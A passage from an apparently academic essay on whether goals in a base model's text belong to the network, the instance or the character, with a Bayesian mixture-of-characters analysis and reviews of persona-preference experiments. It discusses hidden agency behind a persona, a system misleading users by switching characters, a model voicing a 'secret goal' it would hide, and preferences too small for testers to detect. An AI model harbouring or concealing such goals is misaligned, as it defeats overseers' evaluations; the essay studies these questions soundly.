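Treating a particular piece of hardware as the goal's owner doesn't help. Companies that run these systems often spread one conversation over several machines, with one step running in New York and the next in Texas. They also run many conversations on the same chip at once. A chip processing both the seller's story and the buyer's story would be no more coherent than the network itself.

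### The instance

Beckmann and Butlin think the instance, whatever hardware it runs on, is a stronger candidate to own the goal than the network or the hardware, because of how information travels through a text.

The mechanism is called attention. At each layer, the network computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and stores them in a cache. Roughly, the key indicates what kind of information is available and the value contains that information. At a later token, the network computes a third list, a query, and brings in the values whose keys match it best. In the house sale, this lets the network use what it computed about the seller's limit in the first paragraph when it reaches the buyer's third offer. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Meta's Llama 3 70B, a prediction made after 100 tokens draws on 64,000 such links, from 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers,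 and that each link carries 128 numbers.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that a conversation with a language model involves a lasting interlocutor. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote his argument from *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) that each step in a conversation is a separate processing event, perhaps in Vancouver, then Virginia, then Texas, and that only a written record connects the steps. Similarly, a doctor who takes over a patient and reads a colleague's notes doesn't become that colleague. Birch allows that momentary mental states could occur within a single step, but he thinks the companion who seems to be there throughout is an illusion.

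*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies that Birch assumes a physical criterion, on which someone persists only if enough of the same physical processes do. By that standard, a machine that destroyed your body and built an exact replica on Mars would kill you. This isn't quite fair to Birch, who also says that there is no psychological continuity, the chain of memories, intentions and other states through which a person's earlier mental life shapes their later one. Keeling and Street answer that part of his case more directly. Unlike the two doctors, who have different minds, two running copies of one network are functional duplicates. If the second doctor had exactly the first one's memories and dispositions, we would presumably say the chain continued.

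Beckmann and Butlin add that attention passes on much more than the text. When Claude chose "rabbit" as a rhyme before starting the line, attention carried that choice forward until the word appeared.

However, the text and the weights determine everything in the cache. When a conversation moves to a new server, operators usually run the network over the whole text again, which produces almost exactly the same numbers. An instance therefore can't have an intention that a fresh copy, given the same text, would lack. Birch could say that an instance is still just a written record and a reader.

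Birch's point seems less damaging to goal attribution than it first looks. If the network computes the seller's limit from the opening and uses it twenty lines later to turn down an offer, that state functions partly as a standing aim, whether the machine stored or recomputed it. Base models use attention too, so the argument applies to them, though the rhyming example came from an assistant.

Some conversations start on one network and finish on another, for example when a company routes harder questions to a larger model. Chalmers thinks there is still one interlocutor, which he identifies with the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the second network can't use the first one's cache. If the switch came just after "His hunger", the new network would have to form its own plan and might write "grew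 into a lifelong habit". They would count two minds in succession. This dispute doesn't affect the case where a single base model writes a whole story, because the thread then contains only one instance.

The main problem with attributing goals to the instance is that those goals may not be coherent. Philosophers usually raise this problem about assistants, whose character can change partway through a conversation under pressure from a user. With a base model, the problem arises even when no character changes. An assistant's instance normally writes one side of a dialogue, but a base model's instance writes the seller, the buyer and the narrator. If the instance has every goal its text expresses, it wants a high price when it writes the seller's lines and a low price when it writes the buyer's.

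### The character

The seller doesn't have this problem, because her aims are consistent throughout, but it is unclear whether she exists.

Keeling and Street defend realism about characters. They argue that the characters in conversations with language models plausibly exist, have beliefs, desires and intentions, and are psychologically continuous. They rely on Dennett's account of real patterns in behaviour. They contrast these characters with Wilson, the volleyball with a painted face that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Physics fully explains what Wilson does. If Chuck's brother landed on the island and each man separately predicted Wilson's behaviour from its supposed moods, nothing would make their predictions converge. But a chatbot's character responds to users, so two users who expected it to refuse a request and saw it comply would both have to revise their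 view of it in the same way.

However, being useful for prediction isn't enough to show that a character has a goal, as Keeling and Street illustrate with a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict the game quite well from the Queen's desire for courtly order. He can predict it equally well from Roberta's desire to keep the game going and her beliefs about what the Queen is like, which also explain the moments when someone breaks character to argue about the rules. The two players' minds explain everything that adding minds for the two characters would, so the Queen doesn't have a mind of her own.

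The same reasoning would make the mind of a language model's character redundant if the network playing the character had a mind like Roberta's. Keeling and Street argue that the network has no such mind, since no unified psychology shows up outside the role. Without a player's mind to explain the behavior, the character's mind is no longer redundant.

Keeling and Street acknowledge that this argument supports treating the character as the goal's owner only if interpretationism is true. The argument also fits base models less well than chatbots. Keeling and Street treat fictional characters such as Frodo Baggins as a separate subject, and they hold that a character's mind is merely potential until a language model actually interacts with a user or another model. If a tester types the buyer's lines, the seller in the house sale seems to qualify. If the base model writes both parts, it is hard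 to identify an interaction, and the seller seems closer to a fictional character. Yet her refusals could be word for word the same in both cases, and it would be odd if she wanted a high price only when somebody else was typing the buyer's lines.

Some characters are also too thin to count as having goals. If a user tells a model "You are a pirate", the instruction and the model's text prediction may be enough to explain everything it then says, without attributing desires to a pirate. To count, the seller must do things that the opening doesn't largely determine.

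Even in the favourable cases, a fictionalist would deny that there is a real desire. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) approaches chatbots through make-believe. Applied to the house sale, this would make it true in the story that the seller wants a high price, just as it is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories that Holmes lives in Baker Street. A fictionalist can make every prediction that a realist makes, so they again disagree about whether successful prediction is all there is to having a desire.

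The representational criterion raises a different difficulty. Any state that represents a high price is in the network's activations, and the seller is a character with no internal states of her own. The state can belong to her only if guiding her behaviour is enough to make it hers.

### Personas, and the case of Phineas Gage

Beckmann and Butlin suggest two ways to give characters a firmer basis. They use "persona" more narrowly than most writers, to mean a stable profile of values and traits that the network can return to and researchers can recognise when it recurs. A model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona in this sense. They draw on research suggesting that personas correspond to regions in a network's activations.

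On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of an instance during which one persona is active. If the persona changes halfway through a conversation, one mind ends and another begins. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running network that produce behaviour whenever a particular persona is active, in any conversation. Suppose a user grows attached to "Aura", Chalmers's name for the kind of conscious-seeming entity that people tell him they have found in a chatbot. The user loses the account, starts again and prompts the same network into the same persona. The model-persona view supports the natural reaction that this is Aura again.

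The main objection to the model-persona view is that the two Auras share no memories. They may even hold contradictory beliefs at the same time, because different users have told them different things. Beckmann and Butlin reply that one person's beliefs can change over time with experience, and that a mind with parallel branches needn't be any stranger. They accept that the view also depends on personas having natural boundaries. If one persona blends into the next, nothing determines whether Aura has come back or a similar character has replaced her.

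It is doubtful that a base model contains an owner for the goal on either view. Beckmann and Butlin name three likely personas: the helpful assistant, an "evil" persona and Aura. Their evidence comes mostly from post-trained models, and developers deliberately train models to adopt the assistant persona. A house seller is much more like Darwin, a role that the network can play without settling into it. The instance-persona view also assumes one persona at a time, whereas the seller and the buyer alternate. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a milder version of this problem in chatbots, where the assistant's persona seems to switch off while the network processes the user's words. They prefer to say that the persona still counts as active if the network is poised to return to it. In the house sale, the network is always poised to return to both characters, so two minds would then be present in one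 instance throughout.

A comparison with brain injury supports treating the instance as the owner of the goal, even when its character changes. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railroad worker, was responsible and mild-mannered until an iron rod passed through his skull, after which he became impulsive and irreverent. The standard view is that he remained the same person, although people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". If so, an instance might also survive a complete change of character. Beckmann and Butlin think memory is the strongest similarity between the two cases. Gage remembered his life before the accident, and a new persona has access to everything the network computed under the old one.

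Keeling and Street think that whether a character remains the same one depends on how it changes. A character that drifts over a long conversation may remain the same, like a child growing up. If a user's trick prompt transforms it at once, they think a new character may have replaced the old one. They compare this to sudden neurological damage, which they think leaves open whether enough continuity survives for the person to be the same.

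The comparison with Gage fails because the rod damaged his brain, while a change of character in the middle of a text leaves the weights unchanged. Deleting the paragraph that caused the change brings the old character back, but Gage's injury couldn't be undone. Gage also had one body, which is much of the reason for calling him one man, and an instance has no equivalent.

Whether the same individual survives in this case is a separate question from whether the goal does. Someone can give up an ambition and remain the same person, so a change of aim halfway through a story doesn't by itself rule out the instance as the goal's owner. The objection to the instance is that it would have to hold the seller's and the buyer's aims at once.

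### Agency behind the character

Even if the seller has a goal, something else might have one too. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether an AI assistant contains any agency besides its character's. By agency they roughly mean having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states.

On the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster that people draw holding a friendly mask, the network is an agent with its own goals, perhaps alien ones, and plays the assistant only while that serves them. On the view at the opposite extreme, the network is like an operating system or a simulation engine. The characters in the simulation pursue goals, but the engine has none, just as the laws of physics have none.

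The router view lies between them. If developers trained an assistant to keep users engaged, the network might learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even though no character wanted that. Marks and colleagues give a second example, involving deception. A network can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics came up. Bob doesn't know what happened, so the system would mislead the user without any character lying.

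Marks and colleagues also consider person-like agents behind the visible character. One is an actor, a second character who is playing the first. The other is the implied author of the text, or the plot itself, which may lead to an outcome the character never intended. For example, a sincerely helpful assistant could be a character in a story about how a helpful assistant becomes corrupt.

They developed these views to explain assistants, and only some of them carry over to base models.

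| View | Agency besides the visible character's | Does it concern base models? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The network's own, possibly alien | Only in an extreme version, which Marks and colleagues set aside |
| Router | A mechanism that selects characters | No, it would develop during post-training |
| Operating system | None | Yes, this is how people typically view base models |
| Actor | A second character playing the first | Possibly |
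| Author or narrative | An implied author's, or the plot's | Yes, whenever the text is a story |

Marks and colleagues say that people typically view pre-trained models as predicting probable continuations "without having their own agency". In a footnote, they mention but don't discuss the more extreme idea that even a base model is an agent that operates the predictor for its own ends. That is reasonable in an article about assistants, but it means they report the usual view of base models without arguing for it. Such an agent would be hard to rule out by reading the model's stories, because it could write whatever a good predictor would write until it had a reason to do otherwise.

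### Authors and actors

Marks and colleagues compare a base model to an author, who has to understand the characters' psychology to write them. A novelist writing about a poisoner wants a good book, even though the poisoner wants the victim dead. If the network is like the novelist, the seller can want a high price without the network wanting one. The argument that the goal belongs to the character requires this to be possible.

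Comparing the network to a novelist is misleading if it suggests that the network has a goal beyond those of its characters. A novelist has a life outside writing and reasons for choosing to write about a poisoner, while a base model writes about whatever its prompt contains. Its ability to write the character is not evidence that it has a further goal.

A story can also have an implied author who isn't the network. Suppose the house sale reads like a moral tale about greed, in which the seller turns down several good offers and is left with an empty house that nobody will buy. She has failed by her own standard, but the teller of such a tale would want that ending. So a bad sale may be evidence of a goal that belongs to the implied author. Like the seller, the implied author is a product of the network and disappears when the prompt changes.

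A base model may write a character's words without sharing the character's goals, just as an actor playing Macbeth doesn't want the Scottish throne. But actors can also bring their own goals into a role. Marks and colleagues imagine one who has Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. Hamlet has no reason to want this, so the audience has to explain the demand by what the actor wants. If characters in a base model's unrelated stories all worked around to the same irrelevant demand, for example, that would be a reason to look for an agent behind them.

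Taken literally, though, acting presupposes a goal, because an actor intends to play the part and knows it is a part. If that were true of the network, it would have at least one desire of its own, to keep up the performance, and Shanahan and colleagues introduced role play to avoid attributing desires to it. Unlike the network, an actor can also stop. Roberta can put down the dice and talk as herself about the rules. When a base model finishes with the seller, it may go on to the next chapter, a reader's review or the copyright notice, but it is still continuing a text.

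## What consistent pursuit under one prompt shows

Suppose a tester runs the opening about the skilled negotiator a thousand times with all kinds of buyers, and in nearly every story the seller works for a high price and gets one. It is tempting to conclude that the network wants a high price. With x for the opening and G for the outcome, the inference is:

1. Under prompt x, the outputs steadily promote G.
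2. Whatever steadily promotes G has G as a goal.
3. What promotes G here is the network.

Therefore, the network has G as a goal.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### How steady, and across what

A tester can check premise 1, but a single transcript is poor evidence for it. Once the seller in a story has refused a few times, the model is more likely to keep writing a seller who refuses, so twenty refusals in one story are closer to one observation than to twenty.

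In *ANIMASK* (2026), language models replay stories from books and scripts, playing characters whose assigned personas include goals. Only seven of 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, which is a reason to measure premise 1 rather than assume it.

Premise 2 is false as stated, because a refrigerator steadily warms the kitchen without having that as its goal. The behavioural criterion excludes the refrigerator because it requires consistent pursuit in varied circumstances, and a refrigerator does nothing to replace the heat lost when somebody opens a window.

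Premise 2 is plausible for a network only if the circumstances include other prompts. Premise 1 then has to meet the same standard, but it covers only one prompt, and the network fails that standard as soon as the story is about a buyer.

On some accounts, desire requires more than action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates it with tendencies to act, feel and think in certain ways. Nora, who wants tea, will typically make some, and will feel the urge for it if she can't have it right away. These broader criteria don't help us choose between the seller and the network, since a story can describe the seller's longing as easily as her haggling. We can therefore grant that something in the house sale has the goal and ask whether it is the network.

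### A predictor with no preference

Premise 3 doesn't follow from the fact that the network computes every word the seller says, though that fact makes it sound trivially true. The network computes the buyer's words too, and a short calculation shows that a predictor with no preference among outcomes would write an equally consistent seller.

Let c stand for a character who might be acting in the text. The probability of a continuation y is then a sum over the possible characters:

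p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(y|x, c)

The factor p(c|x) is the probability that the text so far is about character c, and p(y|x, c) is the probability that this character's story continues with y. By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) is proportional to p(c) · p(x|c), so the more likely the earlier text is for a character, the more probable that character becomes. No term in the formula represents an outcome that the network favours.

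Imagine a story about an office with a shared cash tin. Each day, the main character either takes money from the tin or puts some in. Suppose the training text contains equal numbers of takers, who take with probability 0.95, and givers, who take with probability 0.2. An accurate predictor would give these probabilities:

| Story so far | Probability that the character is a taker | Probability that the next act is a taking |
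|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| One taking | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Three takings | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Three givings | 0.0002 | 0.20 |

A taker would take three times in a row with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86, and a giver with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. If the two were equally likely at the start, a taker is now about 107 times as likely as a giver, which gives it a probability of about 0.99. The probability that the next action is also a taking is then 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.94.

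When a story begins with three acts of giving, the network predicts that the next act will be taking only a fifth of the time. A tester who saw only stories that begin with three acts of taking might say that the network is determined to empty the tin. The weights are the same in both cases, and neither prediction depends on a preference about the tin.

The calculation also shows how a character can seem to change suddenly. If one character in a hundred is a taker, the probability that the character is a taker rises from 1% to 5%, 19%, 52%, 84% and 96% over the first five takings. The predictor applies the same rule throughout, but an observer might think that the system acquired a goal around the third taking, or stopped hiding one.

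### Whether real networks work this way

The formula alone proves little, because we can write any distribution as such a sum if we invent a new character for every text. It explains something only if fairly few characters predict a lot of text. This is hard to check directly. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) points out that nobody knows a pretrained model's prior over personas, and that there is no exact posterior to compare its behaviour with.

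The most direct test so far used post-trained models. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 sample exchanges in which the answers fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then asked whether a new statement was something the model would say, and measured the probability of the answer that fitted the persona. Their formula for the log odds of the persona is

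log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b reflects the prior odds, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of any steering towards the persona. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. On data not used in the fit, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas. Steering shifted the log odds by about the same amount regardless of how many examples the prompt contained, as if it had changed the prior.

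The exponent 1 − α means that evidence accumulates more slowly than Bayes' rule implies. For example, if α were 0.5, three instances of the character taking from the tin would count as only √3, or about 1.7. The probability of the character taking from it again would then be 0.90 instead of 0.94, so the character would still look consistent.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a similar pattern when a model reads. The researchers measured how surprising each token was in responses written in character, first under the prompt that had set up the role and then under "You are a helpful assistant". Surprise started much higher under the assistant prompt than under the role prompt, but fell towards the role prompt's level over several dozen tokens. We would expect this if reading the text moved probability from the assistant to the role.

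In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of the unknown posterior by using artificial text. They wrote programs that move between hidden states and emit letters with probabilities that depend on the state. Given the program and the letters so far, the probability of each hidden state can be calculated exactly. The researchers fed 20,000 letters at a time to six open models, and linear probes recovered these probabilities from the activations. The best fit for each combination of model and program had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Replacing the models' internal estimate with an unrelated one made their predictions much worse, so the predictions depended on the original estimate.

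One of the six models was Llama-3.1-8B, its developer's name for a base model, so this result is closer to our case than the persona experiments are. However, a hidden state in a string of letters has no aims. The result shows that such networks can track a mixture of possible sources, which the cash-tin calculation requires.

Real networks also depart from the calculation. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave base and post-trained models a series of coin flips whose bias changed halfway from 75% heads to 25%. A rule that gradually discounts older flips often fitted the models' predictions better than ordinary Bayesian updating did. In a similar test, *BayesBench* (2026) found that larger models often became overconfident, pushing their predictions towards 0 or 1. An overconfident network might have the taker take 99% of the time instead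 of 94%. So pursuit can be steadier than the training text supports without coming from a preference.

### The effects are real, and people vary too

Defenders of the inference sometimes reply that a simulation of an agent is an agent. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated calculator gives real answers, because a calculator only has to turn inputs into the right outputs. Choosing what to say to a buyer seems more like arithmetic than like weather. If somebody connects the model to an email account and a real house is for sale, the seller's counter-offers are real, and a buyer who gives way pays more. Shanahan and colleagues, who deny that the simulator has any goals, concede much of this. They write that once role play can affect the world through a user or email, the distinction between role-playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little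 moot".

The reply is correct about the effects, which may be all that matters to a buyer. It also gives some support to the claim that the seller has a goal. However, it doesn't support premise 3, because its claim is that the simulated thing is an agent, not that the simulator is. One computer can run two chess programs against each other. Both programs play to win, but we wouldn't conclude that the computer wants either side to win.

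Another reply is that people's goals also change with context, so if such changes ruled out having goals, few people would have any. A lawyer may bargain for a seller on Monday and a buyer on Tuesday, and we would still say she had a goal on Monday.

This is a good reason not to deny that the network has a goal merely because its behaviour varies. But the lawyer also has aims that carry over from one day to the next: she wants her fee and her reputation, which explain why she works for both clients and which clients she would refuse. For a base model, we would need to find something similar that carries over between prompts, and steady behaviour under one prompt can't show that it exists.

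A defender could argue that a lawyer who forgets each client overnight and cares only about the job in front of her would still seem to want a high price on Monday. If she does, the goal belongs to the lawyer as she is on Monday. Her counterpart in a language model is the instance or the character, so the example doesn't support the conclusion about the network.

### Conditional goals

A defender might instead say that the network has a conditional goal, which is to pursue G when the prompt calls for it. People often have conditional goals. Someone who intends to take an umbrella if it rains has that intention even while the sun is shining.

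The word "if" can introduce the condition under which someone acquires a desire, or a condition within a desire they already have. "If Tom drinks two glasses of wine, he wants to sing" describes how Tom acquires a desire, and he may have no interest in singing when he is sober. "Tom wants to sing at the wedding if his sister asks him to" describes a desire he already has. He may learn the words in advance and watch for her signal. If she never asks, his desire hasn't been frustrated, because its condition was never met.

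If "a high price when prompted so" works like the sentence about wine, it only says that this prompt leads to text in which somebody pursues a high price. Calling that a goal of the network would then add no prediction. Together with the matching goals for buyers, martyrs and everyone else, it would just restate the formula for the mixture of characters, with each p(y|x, c) renamed as a goal of the network.

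If the conditional goal works like the sentence about the wedding, it also implies that the network should prepare for the condition before it holds. Suppose a story opens with a woman who hasn't decided whether to sell her house. A network with the conditional goal might give the house a new roof, or have a rich admirer move in next door, more often than human authors do in stories that begin this way. Merely recognising an unusually worded opening as one about a seller wouldn't count, since any good predictor does that.

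Researchers could also look for a persistent state inside the network that they can suppress to stop the pursuit of high prices without making other determined characters less determined. If they could stop the seller's haggling only by damaging the network's general ability to write characters who want things, the supposed goal would be nothing more than that ability.

### What a goal of the network's own would add

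The mixture of characters accounts for any behavior the prompt makes likely, so evidence that the network has a goal of its own has to come from behavior the mixture doesn't account for.

A goal that belongs to the network should persist across unrelated prompts and characters with opposing aims. If the network wanted high prices, prices should come out higher than the training text warrants even when the hero is a buyer, and also in a children's story that happens to include an auction. Stories about buyers are especially useful because the character's aim conflicts with the network's supposed aim. Keeling and Street's example of a Dungeons & Dragons game shows how behaviour can have an explanation outside the character. If Cadenza the Bard suddenly began talking about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, Roberta would look to Callum for the explanation, because the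 bard's psychology doesn't provide one.

*ANIMASK* found that caution persists in this way in language models. Where the model's behavior differed from the persona's, the model was more cautious, and knowing the character did not eliminate the difference. But caution is a way of acting that is compatible with many different goals. Developers also commonly train assistants to be careful, so the caution plausibly comes from post-training, which makes the result weak evidence about base models.

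A network-level goal should also affect text that no character is speaking, such as the weather or the survey. In the coin-flip experiment, a post-trained model's preference affected the reported result of a toss, while its base model's results typically stayed near even odds. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document that claimed to explain how to make a biological weapon, without chat formatting, the model always changed the subject.

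Marks and colleagues point out that such traces may come from "persona leakage", in which post-training makes the assistant's traits more likely in everything the network writes. The document's narrator would then share the assistant's scruples, and no further agent would be needed to explain the traces. Some text outside a chat shows no such influence. When a request for a poem about cats reached Claude Opus 4.6 without chat formatting, the model continued the request as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. Traces in text outside the assistant's turns therefore show that something has spread beyond the assistant character, but they don't show whether it is a goal or a trait.

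### The cost of a preference

For a base model, departures from accurate prediction are the most informative evidence, because training penalised them. Take a text that reports the toss of a fair coin, and suppose the network assigns probability q to the side it prefers. Its expected loss is

−½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q)

The expected loss is 0.69 nats at q = 0.5 and 1.20 nats at q = 0.9, where a nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general rule that expected loss is a constant plus the divergence between the data's distribution and the model's. For the coin, the constant is 0.69, and at q = 0.9 the preference adds 0.51.

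The same applies to the house sale. Suppose a third of human stories with this opening end with the seller giving in, but a network that wanted high prices gave that ending a probability of 10%. Its expected loss on the ending would be 0.84 nats instead of 0.64.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that if a simple adjustment would lower the loss, pretraining should already have found it. They tested a consequence of this with question-answering. When base models replied with a word or a sentence, their confidence generally matched their accuracy. For example, answers given with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning broke this match. A well-trained base model is therefore unlikely to retain a large, simple bias towards some outcome in a common kind of text. Such a bias could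 more easily appear after post-training.

A model's predictions can also be inaccurate for reasons that involve no goal. Gupta and colleagues told base models how often a coin landed on heads, and the models generally gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever figure the prompt stated. This bias is not a good reason to think the models wanted heads. Perhaps people who write about coin tosses mention heads more often, in which case the models were predicting the documents well even though they were wrong about the coin. A tester has to compare the network's predictions with the documents it learned from rather than with the world those documents describe.

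Long stories have a further problem because the network has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how these errors accumulate, and cites an earlier finding that models' output becomes more random as it gets longer. A story that drifts away from what a human would have written may not be heading toward any particular ending.

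A departure from comparable human text should favour the same outcome when the tester swaps the labels, such as by attaching the good result to tails instead of heads, if it is to count as evidence of a goal. It should also adapt to obstacles. If the tester adds a survey that finds damp to a story about a house sale, and a second buyer then appears more often than in comparable human stories, that is harder to explain as a verbal habit.

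### Goals that would leave no trace

A small preference adds very little to the loss, because for small biases the extra loss grows with the square of the bias. Giving one side of a fair coin a probability of 0.55 adds 0.005 nats, and giving it 0.501 adds 0.000002. But if the program that generates the text always picks the most likely token, a probability of 0.501 produces the preferred side every time. A tester can read the 0.501 directly from the network's output, but probably doesn't know the true rate in the training documents precisely enough to call it a bias.

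A strong preference can also escape correction if it shows only in rare contexts. The full 0.51 nats, incurred once in ten billion tokens, raises the average loss by about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats. If the context never occurred in training, the preference added nothing to the training loss, and a tester would see it only by coming across the right context.

Finally, the network might have a goal that accurate prediction serves. The goal might be to predict well, or it might be something else, with the network predicting accurately because training would otherwise change it. The second possibility is less likely in a base model, because prediction training never rewarded steering the world. Such a goal would have had to arise by accident or as a by-product of something useful for prediction. As long as accuracy serves the goal, only evidence from the activations could reveal it.

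## Experiments that change the character and keep the network

A goal that belongs to the network should remain when the character changes. Six recent studies are relevant. They either give one network different roles or compare a network before and after post-training. Only three include experiments on a base model, and only one of those measures preferences in the base model's own answers, so most of the evidence is about assistants.

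### The coin flip

Marks and colleagues built their coin-flip test from ten tasks. Anthropic had already reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers five of them and would rather not do the other five. The researchers paired each preferred task with each of the other five, which gave 25 pairs. They used each pair in two prompts, one where heads led to the preferred task and one where tails did, for a total of 50 prompts.

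The researchers rescaled the model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" to sum to one, so 88% and 1% would become about 99% and 1%. Each pair appeared both ways round, so a habit of writing "heads" would by itself average out at 50%.

The missing word was in the user's turn, so the preference affected words that the Assistant character doesn't speak, even though post-training concentrates on the assistant's turns. By the behavioural criterion, this is some evidence of a goal that extends beyond the Assistant, though only in the post-trained network.

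Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, or learned to predict texts in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. Their other explanation, persona leakage, explains a narrator with scruples better than it explains the coin results. If a user shared Claude's preferences but reported the toss honestly, the unwanted task would still come up half the time.

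The two lists reflect Claude's preferences, so the base model's near-even odds rule out only that it shares those preferences, at least in this kind of text. If the base model favoured tasks involving stories over tasks involving numbers, the effect would cancel out across the 50 prompts unless Claude's two lists happened to differ in the same way.

A better test for a base model would use its own output probabilities. A tester could pair up hundreds of randomly chosen outcomes, assign one outcome in each pair to heads and the other to tails, and fit utilities to the probabilities the model gives each side of the coin. The tester could then check whether those utilities predict the model's probabilities for new pairs. The tester would also need the same measurements on human writing, since a coin in a story often lands the way the plot requires.

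Marks and colleagues also describe a goal that came only from the text. They asked Claude Opus 4, another post-trained model, how it differed from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning, which mentioned not revealing "my secret goal of". Claude completed the phrase with making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and then gave an ordinary answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal. The character planned to hide the goal but did nothing else to pursue it, so it would probably fail a behavioural test, and the episode gives no reason to attribute the goal to the network.

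### A preference vector

The coin-flip test measures only what a model writes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal state behind a model's choices and asked whether different characters share it. They studied two post-trained models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

They showed each model two tasks at a time and had it choose one to complete. The pool of 6,000 tasks included real chatbot requests, maths problems and requests for help with crimes. From the choices they fitted a utility for each task, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. They then trained a linear probe to predict that utility from the activations x close to the end of the user's message:

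predicted utility = w · x + b

The weights w define a direction in the activations that Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. They trained it only on choices the model made as its default Assistant, without a prompt describing a character. The table compares the two models.

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and fitted utilities on new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
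| The same, on topics left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Probe picks the matching task out of 50 after a one-sentence change to a biography | 36 of 40 | 26 of 28 |
| Harmful tasks score above harmless ones under an evil character | In one of two positions | No |
| Largest change in the chance of choosing a task when steering at equal strength | 0.94 | 0.06 |

A probe could predict utilities well just by detecting the type of task. To check for this, Gilg and colleagues gave the model a ten-sentence biography to adopt and changed only one sentence. For example, the person was fascinated by talks on AI in one version and found them painfully dull in another. The tasks stayed the same, but the probe nearly always picked out the task that matched the changed interest. Prompts such as "you adore cheese" also shifted the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and these shifts correlated at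 about 0.95 with the shifts in the model's choices.

### The same direction under an evil character

The hardest test used the character Damien Kross, described in his prompt as enjoying cruelty for its own sake and finding constructive tasks disgusting. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless request on the same topic for each, and supplied replies that complied with the requests. They read the probe at the end of each reply. When Gemma was the Assistant, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones on average. When the Kross prompt came before the same exchanges, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher.

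For comparison, the researchers trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that represents the content of a text. This probe scored harmful tasks lower for both characters, by 3.23 for the Assistant and by 1.01 for Kross. With Gemma's own probe, the difference also kept its sign under a prompt for the seemingly conscious Aura, so an unusual character is not enough to cause the reversal.

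However, the reversal appeared only on Gemma and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message on Gemma, and in both positions on Qwen, the difference shrank towards zero under Kross but didn't change sign.

On Gemma, the vector followed what the current character favours. If it had represented a preference of the network that held across roles, harmful tasks should have kept their low scores under Kross. By the representational criterion, this result supports attributing the preference to the character, or to the instance while it plays that character, more than to the network.

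However, a network that predicts Kross's words has to represent what he would like, whether or not it likes anything itself. Gilg and colleagues call the vector an evaluative representation, but when the model is playing a role, such a representation is hard to distinguish from a prediction of what the character will choose.

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) raises a similar problem for claims that language models have states that function like pleasure and displeasure. An internal state that varies with good and bad events could be a preference, a judgement about what is valuable, or a way of tracking how a character feels, as an actor keeps track of an injured character's pain without being hurt.

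Sofroniew and colleagues, in a study that Williams examines, found directions for 171 emotion concepts in the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model represented the current speaker's emotions along one set of directions and the other party's along a second set. It used the same two sets for the Assistant, the user and characters in stories. The preference vector may likewise represent what the current speaker would choose, whoever that is.

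### What the characters share

Gilg and colleagues also applied the Assistant's probe in Gemma to six other characters, including a slacker who avoids effort and Kross, a mathematician who dislikes vague tasks. Kross's utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.15, so the predictions of a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences should correlate with his utilities at about the same level. The actual correlation was +0.24, which is better but still weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation in his utilities.

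They then trained a probe on each of the seven characters and tested it on the other six. All 42 combinations beat the baseline for their pair of characters, and the average correlation was about 0.44. The characters therefore seem to share some of the machinery for representing preferences. They could still have different goals, just as a calculator uses the same circuits to work out a seller's profit and a buyer's savings.

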